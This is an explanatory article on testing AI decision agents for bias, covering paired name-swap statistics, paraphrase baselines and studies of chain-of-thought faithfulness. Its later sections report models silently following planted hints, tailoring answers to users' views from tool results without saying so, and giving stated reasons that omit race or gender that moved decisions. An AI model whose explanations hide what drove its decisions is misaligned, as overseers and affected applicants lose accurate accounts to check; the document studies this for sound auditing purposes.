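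One run per version is enough to estimate an average effect if there are many cases. With a budget of 10,000 runs, running 5,000 pairs once gives a more precise average than running 1,000 pairs five times, because the additional cases also average out the differences between applicants. A claim about one applicant needs repeated runs of that applicant's file. Five runs of 1,000 pairs do not count as 5,000 independent pairs, so a tester who repeats runs should average the runs for each version of a file before comparing the versions.

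A flip rate measured from single runs is hard to interpret, even with the model's randomness switched off. In one condition, Young and Matthews deleted the name, age and gender from every record, which should have made the two versions of each pair identical. DeepSeek-V3.1 still rated the two versions differently in 11.9% of pairs, compared with 12.0% when the names and genders were present, so nearly all of its flips could be variation between runs. They measured that variation only for Gemini 3 Flash, which changed its rating for 2 of 499 repeated records, so their 5% allowance for noise was probably far too low for DeepSeek.

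The direction of the flips, however, depended on whether names and genders were present. With them, DeepSeek rated the woman as less urgent 2.15 times as often as the man. When they were removed, the ratio was 1.00, as expected if those flips were random.

### The loan case worked through

Suppose the lender builds 1,000 pairs, with a woman's name in version A and a man's name in version B, and runs each version once.

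| | B approved | B rejected |
|---|---|---|
| A approved | 500 | 60 |
| A rejected | 25 | 415 |

The flip rate is the share of pairs with different decisions, or (60 + 25) / 1,000 = 8.5%. The net effect is the approval rate for A minus the rate for B, or 56.0% − 52.5% = 3.5 percentage points. The 500 pairs approved under both A and B cancel out, so (60 − 25) / 1,000 gives the same result.

If the names made no difference on average, each flip would be equally likely to favour either version, like a coin toss. Eighty-five tosses should give about 42 or 43 on each side, and the lender got 60 and 25. McNemar's test measures how surprising that split is:

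(60 − 25)² / (60 + 25) = 35² / 85 = 14.4

The 915 pairs with matching decisions do not affect this statistic. A value of 14.4 gives a p-value of about 0.00015. If the names had no average effect, a split at least this uneven would occur about 1.5 times in 10,000 such tests. The p-value is not the probability that the agent is unbiased. When there are only a few flips, the tester should calculate the coin-toss probability exactly. In this example, the exact calculation gives about 0.0002.

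The p-value says little about the size of the effect, so the lender also needs an interval. The standard error of the net effect is

√(85 − 35²/1,000) / 1,000 ≈ 0.0092

or 0.92 percentage points. Going 1.96 standard errors either way gives a 95% interval of about 1.7 to 5.3 points. On files like these, then, women's names probably raise the approval rate by somewhere between 2 and 5 points.

The interval has to account for the pairing. A formula for two unrelated groups of 1,000 applicants treats the large differences between applicants as noise, so it would give an interval of roughly −0.9 to 7.9 points, which includes zero. Arcuschin and colleagues used a formula of this kind, the Agresti–Caffo method. That may be why a third of the 52 biases they detected have intervals that include zero, even though all of them passed McNemar's test.

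The name may have changed the outcome for more than 35 applicants, since a net effect of 3.5 points could also come from helping 50 and hurting 15. The test can't identify the affected applicants, because some of the 85 flips would have happened without any edit.

### When the measures disagree

Group disparity is the difference between the approval rates of actual groups on unaltered files. Suppose half of the lender's 1,000 files came from women and half from men, and the agent approves 50.5% of the women and 58% of the men. The disparity is 7.5 points against women, although the name swap showed an effect of 3.5 points in their favour. Both figures can be correct if the women in this sample have lower incomes than the men. If the lender removed the effect by having the agent treat every file as it now treats those with men's names, the disparity would grow to about 11 points.

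An agent can also have a flip rate of zero and a large disparity, for instance if it ignores names but penalises career gaps, which are more common among women. *Belief-Sim* (2026) therefore warns that a low flip rate does not guarantee fairness, and that a flip does not always mean stereotyping.

Young and Matthews's results show how much the measures can differ. The two middle columns below are calculated from their published flip rates and ratios. The net effect is the share of pairs in which only the woman lost urgency minus the share in which only the man did. The last column is the gap, in either direction, between how often the model chose the two most urgent levels for women and for men.

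| Model | Flip rate | Woman rated less urgent | Man rated less urgent | Net effect (points) | Group gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 8.2% | 3.8% | 4.4 | 2.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.7% | 6.7% | 5.0% | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 9.9% | 5.2% | 4.7% | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 12.7% | 6.1% | 6.6% | −0.5 | 0.2 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 43.8% | 21.0% | 22.8% | −1.8 | 0.7 |

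All five models had a group gap below 5 points, the limit Young and Matthews had set in advance as acceptable, but all five also had a flip rate above 5%. Nemotron had by far the highest flip rate, but its flips in opposite directions nearly cancelled out. DeepSeek leaned most clearly against women. Its group gap understates this because the gap compares only the shares of patients in the top two levels, which a change from level 3 to level 4 does not affect.

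A net effect near zero can also hide opposite effects in different groups. GPT-4.1 Nano rated women less urgent 0.80 times as often as men among patients under 45, but 1.68 times as often among those aged 65 and over. DeepSeek's gender bias was strongest for chest pain, where it rated the woman less urgent in 91 pairs and the man less urgent in 10. Such breakdowns are worth making, but each additional test increases the chance of a false alarm.

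### Testing many factors

With the usual threshold of p < 0.05, a factor that has no effect will still appear significant 5% of the time. A lender that tests 40 such factors should expect two false positives on average, and if the tests are independent, it has an 87% chance of getting at least one.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. For 40 factors, the threshold becomes 0.05 / 40 = 0.00125, which keeps the chance of one or more false alarms at or below 5%. The loan result passes at p = 0.00015. A result with p = 0.01 would pass if it were the only test, but it fails here. The count of 40 must include every factor the lender tested, even those it dropped after seeing no effect. Arcuschin and colleagues tested between 30 and 190 factors per model, so their thresholds ranged from about 0.0016 down to 0.0003.

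Controlling the false discovery rate is less strict than using Bonferroni. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported findings, so a long list may contain a few. For 40 factors, the Benjamini–Hochberg method sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the k-th with 0.05 × k / 40, and reports every factor up to the last one that passes. Suppose the four smallest p-values are 0.00015, 0.0009, 0.0021 and 0.0048, and the other 36 are above 0.05. The first four limits are 0.00125, 0.0025, 0.00375 and 0.005, so Benjamini–Hochberg reports all four factors, while Bonferroni reports only the first two.

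*When Names Change Verdicts* (2026) used this method for 330 tests on 11 models, where Bonferroni would have required a p-value below about 0.00015. The study tested whether the flip rate exceeded 5%, the assumed maximum from errors in reading the models' answers. Such a test can flag an agent that is merely erratic, as DeepSeek's results show, so the study also compared each swap with random word changes.

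The Bonferroni correction suits a lender that will publicly name a factor or answer a complaint about it, because one false claim does real harm. Controlling the false discovery rate works for a first screening if the lender will retest the factors on new files before acting.

### How many pairs are enough

A small test can find only large effects. Arcuschin and colleagues calculated the smallest net effect that a test would detect 80% of the time if 20% of the pairs flip:

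| Pairs | Threshold p < 0.05 | Threshold p < 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 8.9 points | 13.1 points |
| 400 | 6.3 points | 9.2 points |
| 800 | 4.4 points | 6.5 points |
| 1,600 | 3.1 points | 4.6 points |

Detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many pairs. A lower flip rate reduces noise, which also makes smaller effects detectable. With the loan agent's flip rate of 8.5%, 1,000 pairs can detect an effect of about 2.6 points at the 0.05 threshold and 3.8 points at the Bonferroni threshold for 40 factors. If the true effect were 3.5 points, the lender would miss it at the Bonferroni threshold in nearly three out of ten such tests. The lender should fix the number of pairs in advance, because checking after every batch and stopping at the first significant result produces extra false alarms.

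Strict thresholds also inflate the measured size of the effects that pass. With 85 flips out of 1,000 pairs, a result passes the Bonferroni threshold only if the measured effect is at least 3.0 points. If the true effect is 2 points, every measurement that passes will be too high. Arcuschin and colleagues suggest reading their effects as lower bounds because their procedure suppresses borderline cases. That is reasonable for the number of biases they found, but the measured effects near the threshold are more likely to be too high. Measuring these effects again on new pairs would correct this.

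If the agent produces a score as well as a decision, comparing scores can reveal smaller effects with the same number of pairs. Yang and colleagues point out that the flip rate misses a drop in the probability of "yes" from 95% to 85%, because the answer is still "yes".

A non-significant result does not show that the factor has no effect. Suppose the lender tests only 200 pairs and finds 10 flips in favour of women's names and 7 in favour of men's. The net effect is 1.5 points, with an interval from about −2.5 to 5.5. That interval includes both zero and the 3.5 points that the larger test found.

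## Separating a bias from general sensitivity to wording

When the lender swapped the names on its test files, the loan agent changed its decision on 85 of 1,000. Some of those changes may have had nothing to do with gender, because almost any edit can change a language model's answer. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) reports that two small models were 6 to 10 percentage points less accurate on multiple-choice questions after a rewording meant to preserve the meaning. Some of their right answers became wrong, and some wrong ones became right. The lender needs to know how many decisions would change after a similar-sized edit unrelated to gender.

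### The paraphrase baseline

Yang and colleagues use three versions of each case: the original, the targeted edit and a paraphrase. They measure how far each edit moves the model's answer. In their medical exam test, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers after a gender swap and 14.1% after a paraphrase, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.27). A 70-billion-parameter model trained in the same way changed 7.4% of its answers after the gender swap and 6.0% after the paraphrase (p = 0.038). Gender probably did affect the larger model, but the swap changed only about one more answer in every 70 questions than the paraphrase did.

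The paraphrase has to change about as much text as the targeted edit. When Yang and colleagues asked a model whether patients could look after themselves at home, paraphrases that changed 5% of the text flipped 6% of its answers, and paraphrases that changed 60% flipped 14%. A gender swap that alters 3% of a file would therefore look harmless compared with a paraphrase that alters 20%.

To match each edit with a paraphrase that changed the same amount of text, the researchers had GPT-5.2 write the paraphrases while a program measured how much had changed. GPT-5.2 had up to 50 attempts to come within half a percentage point of the target. For one patient with arm pain, the gender swap changed a single token (a word or part of a word), so the paraphrase changed only "somewhat intense" to "fairly intense". GPT-5.2 came close enough for 98% of the gender edits, but for only 22% of the edits that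 rewrote more than a fifth of the text.

Flip rates miss shifts in probability that leave the answer unchanged, but Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) picks them up. If P holds the probabilities for the original text, Q those for the edited text, and M the average of the two, then

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), where KL(P‖M) = Σ P(k) log₂ [P(k) / M(k)]

and the sum runs over the possible answers k. The result is 0 if the probabilities are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all. A drop in the probability of "approve" from 95% to 85% gives a JSD of 0.021. A drop from 51% to 49% changes the more likely decision but gives a JSD of only 0.0003.

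For each case i, the comparison is

Δᵢ = JSD(original, targeted edit) − JSD(original, paraphrase)

If gender matters no more than wording, Δ should average zero or less. A one-sided paired t-test checks whether the average is above zero by more than chance would explain. Flip rates need a different test, because each data set yields only one rate per edit. Yang and colleagues randomly draw 1,000 new samples from the cases, with replacement, each the size of the original, and calculate the difference in flip rates for each sample. The p-value is the share of samples in which the targeted edit did not produce more flips than the paraphrase.

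Some providers don't reveal the probabilities that JSD requires. A lender in that position can estimate them by running each version many times.

### What remained after the comparison

Yang and colleagues applied this method to MedPerturb, a set of 100 patient descriptions that other researchers had used to argue that models react to gender and writing style. Two Llama 3.1 models from 2024 answered yes-or-no questions about whether each patient could manage at home, should come in, or needed resources such as tests. The four edits were swapping gender, removing it, adding hesitant phrases such as "I think", and adding colourful language. With three questions, two models and five ways of measuring change, there were 120 tests, and only five were significant after correction.

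All five significant results involved colourful language and the smaller model, and they came from two of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model. They amount to fewer than five separate findings, because the five measures describe the same answers. The measured effects may also be slightly too large, since some paraphrases changed less text than the colourful versions did.

To check that the method could detect a real effect, the researchers swapped the patient's gender and then asked, "Is this patient male?" The smaller model changed its answer 84 percentage points more often after the swap than after a paraphrase. This shows that the method can detect a very large effect, but is little evidence that it can detect a modest one. If the answer changes in 10% of pairs, a test on 100 pairs will usually miss a net effect smaller than about 9 points. The MedPerturb results therefore make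 a large gender effect unlikely in these two models, but don't rule out one the size of the loan agent's 3.5 points.

A larger data set did reveal a bias. Yang and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B, an open model from 2025, 4,472 biographies of professors and nurses and asked for each person's profession. Swapping the gender flipped only 0.7 percentage points more answers than a paraphrase did. But they also fitted a regression that keeps the direction of the change:

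yᵢ(swapped) − yᵢ(baseline) = β dᵢ + error

Here y is the log-odds of "professor", and d is +1 for a swap to female and −1 for a swap to male. The estimate of β was about −0.5, which chance could not plausibly explain. A shift of that size would lower a 50% probability of "professor" to 38%, but a 99% probability only to 98.4%. Few answers changed because the model was usually confident.

The result for DiscrimEval, a 2023 benchmark of decisions about people, is harder to interpret. In each of its 70 scenarios, Yang and colleagues compared 14 variations in age, race or gender with a 60-year-old white man. None changed the Llama models' answers significantly more than a matching paraphrase did. But on the larger model, changing "white" to "Black" raised the log-odds of "yes" by 1.00 on average, enough to take a 50% probability to 73%. The tests measured the size of each change and ignored its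 direction. If paraphrases raised the odds of "yes" as often as they lowered them, while the change of race mostly raised them, the tests could miss a clear racial bias. The published figures don't include the average direction of the paraphrases' effect, so they don't show whether this happened.

Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that their medical samples are small and that a reworded symptom can suggest a slightly different illness. Paraphrases that change the meaning set the baseline too high, which makes a real bias harder to detect. The Llama models are also old, so the study is more useful for its method than as evidence of how current agents behave.

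### Why repeating the same text is not enough

An easier control is to run the original text several times and count how often the answer changes. This measures randomness in the model's output, but it can't measure sensitivity to wording because the wording never changes. For example, randomness explains very little of the 11.7% flip rate that Young and Matthews measured for Gemini 3 Flash, because that model almost never changed its rating of a repeated record. But repetition can't show how much of the 11.7% is due to gender and how much would occur with any change of wording.

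Yang and colleagues tried this weaker control on MedPerturb by collecting ten answers to each version of each question. In 14 of the 24 combinations, the edit changed the answers more than repetition did. Twelve of those 14 effects were not significant when compared with the effects of paraphrasing. The two tests use different statistics, and the comparison with paraphrases is stricter, so wording may not account for all 12. Still, an auditor who only repeated the original text would have reported many effects that may be unrelated to the targeted factor.

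### Random words as a control

*When Names Change Verdicts* uses a different control and covers newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. In February 2026, the researchers asked 11 models to make decisions in ten fields, such as lending, hiring and criminal sentencing. Some edits changed a name or another sign of identity, some changed the prestige of a source, and others restated a fact, for example by turning "95% of patients survived" into "5% of patients died". On average, identity edits flipped 2.2% of decisions, source edits 5.8% and restatements 5.0%. In finance, source edits flipped 22.6%.

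To estimate the noise, the researchers made 300 pairs that differed only in punctuation or a single synonym. The decision changed in about 5% of those pairs, so identity edits changed decisions less often than trivial edits did. The paper concludes that safeguards against demographic bias are broadly effective. That may be right, but a single 5% baseline can't suit every model. Claude Opus 4.6 changed its decision in only 1.3% of all its cases, so its noise level is probably well below 5%, and a 5% baseline would hide a real effect of 3%. A less stable model might need a baseline above 5%.

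The finance result is well above any plausible baseline, but it may not be a fault. One of the edits changed the source of a recommendation from a JP Morgan analyst to a retail investor's blog. Many investors would consider that a good reason to be more careful.

For the random-word control, the researchers planned to make 20 versions of each case by replacing words at random, in the same part of the text and with the same length as the targeted edit. They define the win rate as the share of cases in which the targeted edit produced more flips than the random edits did on average, and they treat a win rate above 55% as evidence of a systematic effect. But under their formula, a case can count as a win only if the targeted edit flipped it, so the win rate can't exceed the flip rate. Even in finance, where the flip rate was 22.6%, the win rate could not have reached 55%. The paper reports no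 win rates, so this control does not support its findings.

Even in a corrected version, random words would match the position and length of the edit but could destroy the meaning, which paraphrases mostly preserve. If a random word replaces "stable" in "stable job", the application contains less evidence of a steady income, and an agent might sensibly reject it. Such flips would make the agent seem more sensitive to wording than it is and could hide a real bias.

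The study also tried to separate noise from bias by comparing the models' written reasons. It classed 80% of 140 flips as "reasoned" because the explanations for the two decisions differed in substance. But a model that flips by chance will usually write a new explanation to go with its new decision, so differing explanations don't distinguish bias from noise.

### The loan case with a baseline

The lender can build its own baseline by rewording each of the 1,000 files that have men's names, changing as much text as the name swap did but none of the facts. It then runs the agent on the reworded files and compares the decisions with those on the originals.

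| Comparison | Approved only the first version | Approved only the second version | Flip rate | Net effect (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman's name vs man's name | 60 | 25 | 8.5% | 3.5 | 1.7 to 5.3 |
| Reworded vs original | 41 | 39 | 8.0% | 0.2 | −1.6 to 2.0 |

The flip rates are almost the same, but the rewording helped about as many applicants as it hurt, while the women's names helped more than twice as many as they hurt. The net effect of the names is 3.3 points larger than that of the rewording, with an interval of about 0.8 to 5.8 points, assuming the two estimates are independent. A lender who compared only the flip rates would miss this evidence of gender bias.

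A bias can change the direction of flips without making them more common. Suppose the agent approves a borderline file 50% of the time, whatever the wording. Two versions of that file get different decisions half the time, with 25% of pairs favouring each version. Now suppose a woman's name raises the chance of approval to 60%. The agent approves only the woman's version in 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% of pairs, and only the man's in 0.4 × 0.5 = 20%. The flip rate is still 50%, but the net effect is now 10 percentage points.

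A flip rate no higher than the paraphrase baseline therefore doesn't show that an agent is unbiased. Relying on it would also favour unstable agents, because the more often an agent flips on paraphrases, the larger the bias that can go undetected. When one answer is better for the applicant than the other, the lender should test the net effect and use the paraphrases to check that rewording alone doesn't produce a similar one. Comparing flip rates is more useful for questions such as the medical ones, where a change from option A to option C is neither favourable nor unfavourable. It can also reveal a factor that helps some applicants and hurts as many others, so that the net effect is zero.

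### Side effects of the words chosen

A directional test such as McNemar's cancels noise that raises decisions as often as it lowers them, but not a side effect that always shifts them the same way. The lender's paraphrases differ from file to file, so their side effects tend to average out. But the names all come from one list, and if the women's names on it sound wealthier than the men's, some or all of the 3.5 points could be an effect of social class. The paraphrases can't reveal this because they don't change the names.

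Even an apparently neutral edit can push answers in one direction. Yang and colleagues used GPT-2 Large, a 2019 model, to repeat an older experiment on pain treatment. Adding the sentence "This patient record has been reviewed" significantly shifted the average probability of refusing treatment for all eight demographic groups. Five of the 28 comparisons between groups showed a significant difference, but in four of those five, a paraphrase of similar size also produced a significant shift. Without the baselines, the five differences would have looked like straightforward evidence of demographic bias. Current models are much more stable than GPT-2, but a lender can't assume they are free of such effects.

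Using more names reduces the problem. Suppose that approval rates vary from name to name with a standard deviation of s points, for reasons unrelated to gender. With k randomly chosen names for each gender, this variation adds a standard error of about

s × √(2/k)

to the net effect. If s is 3 points, one name per gender adds an error of 4.2 points, and running more files with the same two names won't reduce it. Five names per gender add 1.9 points and fifty add 0.6. Combined with the 0.92 points from the original test, the interval around the 3.5-point effect would be roughly −0.6 to 7.6 points with five names per gender, and 1.3 to 5.7 with fifty.

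Testing more names can't remove a side effect that most women's names share, so the lender should also convey gender in other ways, such as "Ms" and "Mr" with initials in one test and a gender field in another. A title is unlikely to have the same side effects as a first name. If the results favour women by about 3 points in every test, gender is the most likely explanation. If they do so only with first names, the report should attribute the effect to those names.

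Young and Matthews retested the two models that had most clearly rated women as less urgent than men, this time changing only the gender word and keeping the name. DeepSeek-V3.1's ratio of flips against women to flips against men fell from 2.15 to 1.57, so the names alone can't explain its bias. Gemini 3 Flash's ratio fell from 1.34 to 1.00, so its bias appeared only when the name and the gender word changed together. However, the two Gemini tests ran on different services, which may have affected the comparison.

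They also replaced some names with others from the same gender and racial group, such as "Keisha" with "Aaliyah". For a test based on names, this is a closer baseline than a paraphrase because it changes the same word as the test does. The lender could likewise replace one woman's name with another and count the decisions that flip.

Tonneau and colleagues found that how a user's group is signalled can affect a model's advice more than which group it is. They measured how much each cue changed the advice on each question and correlated those changes. The correlation was about 0.98 between Black and white users signalled in the same way, but about 0.66 between users of the same race signalled in different ways. The cues also changed the text's reading difficulty, which predicted the advice in all nine combinations of model and task. An auditor who signals race through dialect should therefore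 check whether simpler or more complex sentences have a similar effect when they carry no sign of race.

### Does reasoning create bias or amplify noise?

The distinction between flips and direction also matters for models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Pan, Daly and colleagues (2026), in *Does Thinking Help Fairness?*, tested three open models with about 32 billion parameters, with and without this reasoning. The models predicted whether people earned over $50,000, would reoffend or would default on a credit card payment. The researchers changed each person's sex in the income and credit records, and race in the criminal records, which gave 41,404 usable pairs.

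Without reasoning, the models' two answers matched in 40,716 pairs and differed in 688. Reasoning resolved 620 of those 688 flips (90%) and created 3,508 new ones, in 8.6% of the pairs that had matched. The ratio of created to resolved flips, about 5.7 to 1, understates how well reasoning resolved flips, because far more pairs matched to begin with. Pan and colleagues calculate that created flips would outnumber resolved ones even if reasoning changed the two answers in each pair independently. Still, the total flip rate rose from 1.7% to 8.6%, and it rose in all nine combinations of model and task.

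Group disparity showed no such pattern, rising in four combinations, falling in four and staying the same in one. Pan and colleagues calculate it from the two versions of the same records, so it equals the size of the net effect. The direction of the created flips explains the mixed result. Applying McNemar's test to the published counts shows a clear direction in four of the nine combinations. For example, reasoning led QwQ-32B to predict reoffending for only the non-white version in 269 pairs and for only the white version in 82. General sensitivity to wording is unlikely to produce such a lopsided split. In the other five combinations, the flips split almost evenly.

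Pan and colleagues argue that those five are not free of bias. They may be right, because a model could use sex against men in some files and against women in others. But their experiment can't distinguish this from general sensitivity to wording, because it had no rewording control. They used a fixed template for every record, so the two versions differed only in the words for sex or race and the matching pronouns. This prevents accidental differences, but it doesn't show how another change of one or two words would have affected the decisions.

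They also switched off the randomness in the models' output, which they say rules out chance variation between runs as the reason for the extra flips. Sensitivity to wording could still explain them, because one changed word early in a long chain of reasoning can alter the next sentence, and then everything after it, even if the word has no bearing on the case. The study therefore shows that reasoning made these models' answers less stable when the words for sex or race changed, but not that most of the new flips were about sex or race.

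A simple control would be to change "This person" to "This individual" in the same records, with and without reasoning. If reasoning raised the flip rate by a similar amount, most of the new flips would probably reflect general instability. If the increase were much smaller, that would be good evidence that the models were responding to sex or race.

Instability and bias can also grow together. When Young and Matthews told DeepSeek-V3.1 to reason step by step, its flip rate rose from 12.0% to 57.5%. Because there were so many more flips, the net effect against women nearly doubled, from 4.4 to 8.6 points, even though the ratio of flips against women to flips against men fell from 2.15 to 1.35. A lender should therefore run both the name swap and the paraphrases with the reasoning setting its agent uses in practice.

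## Comparing the agent's stated reasons with what moved its decision

The lender's tests suggest that women's names raise the loan agent's approval rate by about 3 percentage points. The agent also writes a few paragraphs of reasons for each decision, discussing income, debts and payment history. Stated reasons are faithful if they match the factors that changed the decision, and only the reruns can show whether they do.

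### Omitted, dismissed, cited or substituted

Suppose the lender runs a formal and a casual version of one application 20 times each. The agent approves the formal version 18 times and the casual version once, so tone clearly affects its decision on this application. When the agent explains a rejection, it may omit tone, mention tone but dismiss it (for instance, by writing that informal language has no bearing on creditworthiness), or cite tone as a reason. Only the last explanation is faithful on this point. A dismissal is arguably worse than an omission, because it reassures a reader who had wondered about tone.

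If tone had no effect on the file, the same explanations deserve different verdicts:

| What the explanation contains | Tone changed the decision | Tone had no effect |
|---|---|---|
| Tone cited as a reason | Faithful on this point | Claims an influence that did not exist |
| Tone mentioned and dismissed | Misleading | Accurate |
| No mention of tone | Incomplete | Nothing to report |

An agent can also give a reason that fits the decision but did not produce it. Suppose it writes that it rejected a loan applicant because debt payments take up 38% of income. The lender can change that figure to 20% in the file and run it again. If the agent still rejects the applicant and now cites a short employment history, the debts may have been a pretext, or the debts and the employment history may each have been enough for a rejection. To tell these apart, the lender should improve each one separately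 and then both together. If the agent rejects the file with both improvements, neither stated reason explains the decision.

### The hint experiments

Researchers usually study faithfulness by introducing a known influence. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, and collect the cases where the model switches to that answer. The hint very probably caused the switch, so faithful reasoning should mention it.

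Turpin and colleagues drew wide attention to the problem in 2023. They found that models rarely mentioned such influences in their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer, as Young (2026) recounts in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*. In the same year, Lanham and colleagues altered the reasoning instead of the question. One of their tests replaces the whole chain of thought with an ellipsis. If the answer stays the same, the reasoning was not contributing to it. In 2025, Chen and colleagues gave hints to reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reports that these models often followed a hint without mentioning it.

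Young used the same kinds of hint in a larger experiment in early 2026. Twelve open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, answered 498 exam questions with and without each of five hints, such as a professor's opinion or an answer in the question's metadata. In 10,276 cases, the model switched to the wrong answer that the hint suggested. Young then used three methods to count how often the reasoning acknowledged the hint:

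| Method | Acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|
| Search for 38 keyword patterns | 74.4% |
| Keyword search, then a panel of three language models | 82.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 as the only judge | 69.7% |

By any of these counts, the models acknowledged most hints on average, but the rates varied widely between models. By Claude Sonnet 4's count, they ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Smaller, older models did far worse in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* by Zaman and Srivastava (2025). Three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters didn't mention the hint in at least 80% of the cases where it changed their answer, for every task and hint.

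### How judges confuse mention with use

Young's three methods differ mainly in what they count as an acknowledgement. In one typical case, a model writes that the professor suggested B, goes through the chemistry, and reports that it also arrives at B. The keyword search finds the mention of the professor and counts the hint as acknowledged. Claude Sonnet 4 counts it as unacknowledged because the model presents B as the result of its own analysis.

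For social hints of this kind, the keyword search and panel together found acknowledgement in 97.3% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4 in 53.9%. They disagreed on 885 cases, and in all but two of these, only the keyword-and-panel method found acknowledgement. The gap is partly due to how that method works. *Lie to Me* (2026), a companion study, explains that the method counted any keyword match as faithful and sent only the remaining cases to the panel, which had to decide whether the answer depended on the hint. The method therefore judged most cases by keyword match alone, a looser standard than the panel's.

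Young considers both readings defensible, but the strict one is more useful for an explanation system. In these cases the model changed its answer to match the professor's, so if it writes that it reached that answer independently, it probably gives the reader the wrong cause.

A judge can also count a remark as an acknowledgement when it barely qualifies. One model wrote that an answer seemed "most consistent with the expected format", and Claude Sonnet 4 classified this as a reference to the metadata. The study has no human labels, so it can't show which method is most accurate. The choice of method can greatly change a model's rank. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the twelve models under the keyword-and-panel method and seventh under Claude Sonnet 4. A vendor's claim that its model discloses 95% of influences is therefore hard to interpret without the judge's instructions.

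Much of this trouble comes from using a single yes-or-no label. *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Large (Vision) Language Models* (Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi, 2025) used three. Its judge, GPT-4.1, decided whether the reasoning relied on the bias, mentioned but discarded it, or never mentioned it. These labels separate a false denial from silence. However, the judge's prompt defines the middle category as reasoning that mentions the factor when the model "would have given the same answer without it anyway", which no judge can know from the text. It is better to have the judge label only what the reasoning says about the factor, and to use the reruns to measure the factor's effect.

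### Which influences go unmentioned

Balasubramanian and colleagues tested models that read images as well as text. In one task, a model had to decide which of two objects in a photograph was closer to the camera. The researchers planted hints, marked one option with asterisks, thickened the box around one object or changed the order of the options. Models trained to reason by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, cited these influences far more often than other models, which effectively never did. But even these reasoning models cited an explicit hint much more often than a thick box, and hardly ever cited an object's position.

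Two existing image datasets showed a similar contrast. When models classified birds as water birds or land birds, all of them cited the background at significant rates. When they classified celebrities' hair as blond or not, their answers depended on the person's gender, because blond hair is more common among the women in that dataset. No model gave gender as a reason, although many mentioned it. Balasubramanian and colleagues suspect that models cite an influence when relying on it seems reasonable. They did not test this, but if they are right, an agent is least likely to cite the factors that a lender's policy treats as improper.

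The best evidence on hiring fits that suspicion. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, asked models to screen real CVs under names that signalled race and gender. Every prompt included an instruction not to discriminate, which worked in short prompts. When the researchers added details such as a company's name, location and description of its culture, the models favoured Black and female candidates, with differences in interview rates of up to 12 percentage points. Asking for written reasoning removed the bias in one setting, but the bias returned when the prompt limited interviews to the top 10% of candidates.

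Karvonen and Marks then read the models' reasoning. In one setting, Claude Sonnet 4 chose Black and female candidates for interview 10 to 11 percentage points more often, and its decision on 63 CVs changed when the demographic signal changed. Race and gender never appeared as factors in its reasoning on those CVs. A keyword search and a review by GPT-4o found no mention of race or gender in the explanations of three other models.

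The model cited race or gender in none of the 63 flips, though the true citation rate could still be as high as about 5%. Some of the flips may have been chance, but the 10-point lean means that race or gender must have affected a good number of these decisions.

Sometimes the reasoning shows that something is wrong but not what. Balasubramanian and colleagues found reasoning that supported one answer but ended with the other. For example, a model described a refrigerator as farther away than a door, then concluded that the refrigerator was closer. This happened more often when the planted bias pointed to the wrong answer, so the earlier check for decisions that contradict their reasoning can also find signs of bias. However, these contradictions were less common with visual influences, which the models also cited least.

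### Influences that arrive through tools

In most hint experiments, the hint is in the user's question. But working agents get much of their information through tools, as did the personal agents that looked up a user's finances and rarely disclosed the effect on their recommendations. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies...*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested whether it matters if the hint comes from the user or a tool. They used 15 open-weight models, including recent large ones such as DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6.

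Each test poses a question with two sides, such as how a county board should vote on resettling refugees. The prompt also contains evidence of the user's view, either as a plain summary or as raw material such as emails. The same text appears either in the user's message or in a tool call's result. Among answers that matched the user's view, the researchers counted those whose reasoning stated a decision to tailor the answer to that view. They did not count reasoning that only mentioned the view in passing.

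All 15 models stated this decision less often when the evidence came from a tool, with drops ranging from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1 32B. They also stated it less often when they had to infer the user's view from raw material. Misunderstanding is unlikely to explain this, because in a separate task 11 of the models identified the user's view from the same texts more than 80% of the time.

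Coincidental matches are harder to rule out. Each question has two sides, so a model that ignores the user's view but always picks a side will match that view about half the time, without having made any decision to match it that it could report. Between 43% and 58% of the answers matched, depending on the condition. If tool results influence models less, more of their matching answers will be coincidences, and their reasoning will look less faithful than it is. Gema and colleagues reduce this problem by including only questions on which the model took no firm position without the evidence. They could reduce it further by counting only the questions on which the model changed sides when the user's view did, and their data contain the pairs needed to do so.

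They also had GPT-5.6 Luna read each exchange and score how far the model had tailored its answer. Luna's performance was between 0.71 and 0.73, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Giving Luna the model's reasoning as well as its answer improved this by only 0.01 to 0.02 when the evidence was in the user's message, and made no detectable difference when the evidence came from a tool.

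### Evidence from inside the model

Researchers who can open up a model have another way to find out what moved a decision. A language model converts text into long lists of numbers, called activations, which pass through its layers. Karvonen and Marks took the average activations for texts about two groups, such as Black and White people, and used the difference to find a direction u that tracks race. They did the same for gender. As the model read a CV, they changed every activation v to

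v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b) u

Here ⟨v, u⟩ measures how far v lies along the direction, and b is the midpoint between the two groups. After the edit, every CV sits at the midpoint, so the model can no longer use this direction to tell the groups apart.

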